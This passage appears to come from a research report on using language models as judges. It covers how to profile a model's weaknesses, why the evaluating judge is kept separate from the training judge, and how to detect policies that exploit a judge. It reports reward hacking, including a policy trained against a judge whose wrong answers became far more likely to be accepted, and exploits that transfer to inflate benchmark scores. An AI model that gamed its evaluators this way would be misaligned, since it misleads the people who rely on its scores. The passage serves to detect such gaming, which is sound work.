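Counting the principles that appear in a model's losses would be misleading without comparing them with those in its wins. Suppose a model loses 300 comparisons and wins 500. "Factual accuracy" appears in 120 of the losses and 200 of the wins. That is 40 per cent of each, so its frequency reflects what the prompts require rather than a weakness in the model. "Follows the requested format" appears in 90 losses (30 per cent) and 50 wins (10 per cent), which makes it a better candidate for a real weakness.

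Even then, the judge may have mentioned formatting in comparisons that the model lost for other reasons. Hu and colleagues' judge would be better suited to this because it scores each criterion separately before giving an overall score. A researcher could then compare two models' average scores on each type of criterion. The criteria also come from the prompt alone, so they wouldn't change with the opponent, as DeepSeek-GRM's might.

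The judge's reasons also have to be right. Wang, Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind many correct verdicts. Such critiques wouldn't affect the win rate, but they would put false entries in the profile. One way to test a profile would be to make a copy of the model worse at one skill and see whether that skill rises to the top of the copy's list. Another would be to check whether the profile predicts which new prompts the model fails on.

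### Separating the evaluator from the training judge

When the same model supplies the rewards and grades the finished policy, as in several of the training studies, the error rates measured for it before training no longer apply to that policy.

In Wang's GSM8K experiment, the share of a policy's wrong answers that one judge accepted rose from 16 to 47 per cent during training. If the judge accepted 90 per cent of right answers throughout, and half the policy's answers were right both before and after training, the judge's score would rise from 53 to 68.5 per cent. Correcting the later score with the old error rates would give an estimated accuracy of 71 per cent, 21 points above the policy's unchanged accuracy of 50 per cent.

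Using a separate judge, preferably from another provider, is the cheapest safeguard. Han and Kim tested the effect of adding a second judge on the 23 pairs of models for which voters had a significant preference. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7. When Haiku also had to agree, 7 of the 8 remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 of 23 right, and requiring them to agree changed nothing because they made the same mistake. A second judge can therefore expose an unreliable one, but agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right. Han and Kim report that in Arena's study, human voters agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6 per cent of the time.

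Evaluating with a separate judge offers even less protection when the policy was trained against a judge, because exploits learned against the training judge can transfer to the evaluating one. This happened when GPT-4.1 gave the Llama policy an inflated Arena-Hard score.

Human ratings are a better check if people rate the finished policy's own answers and nobody has used those ratings to train the judge. With 200 ratings, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is small enough to reveal a false gain of 21 points but not one of 3. People can also prefer confident or attractive answers that are wrong, so the test set should include some prompts with exact answers. If the judge's scores rise while accuracy on those prompts doesn't, the policy may have learned to exploit the judge's errors. These prompts can't reveal exploits that appear only in open-ended writing.

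Reading a random sample of answers can find such exploits if they are common and easy to recognise. If an exploit appears in 5 per cent of answers, a sample of 100 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If it appears in 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent. Reading the answers on which two judges disagree most may find rarer exploits sooner, but would miss exploits that work on both judges.
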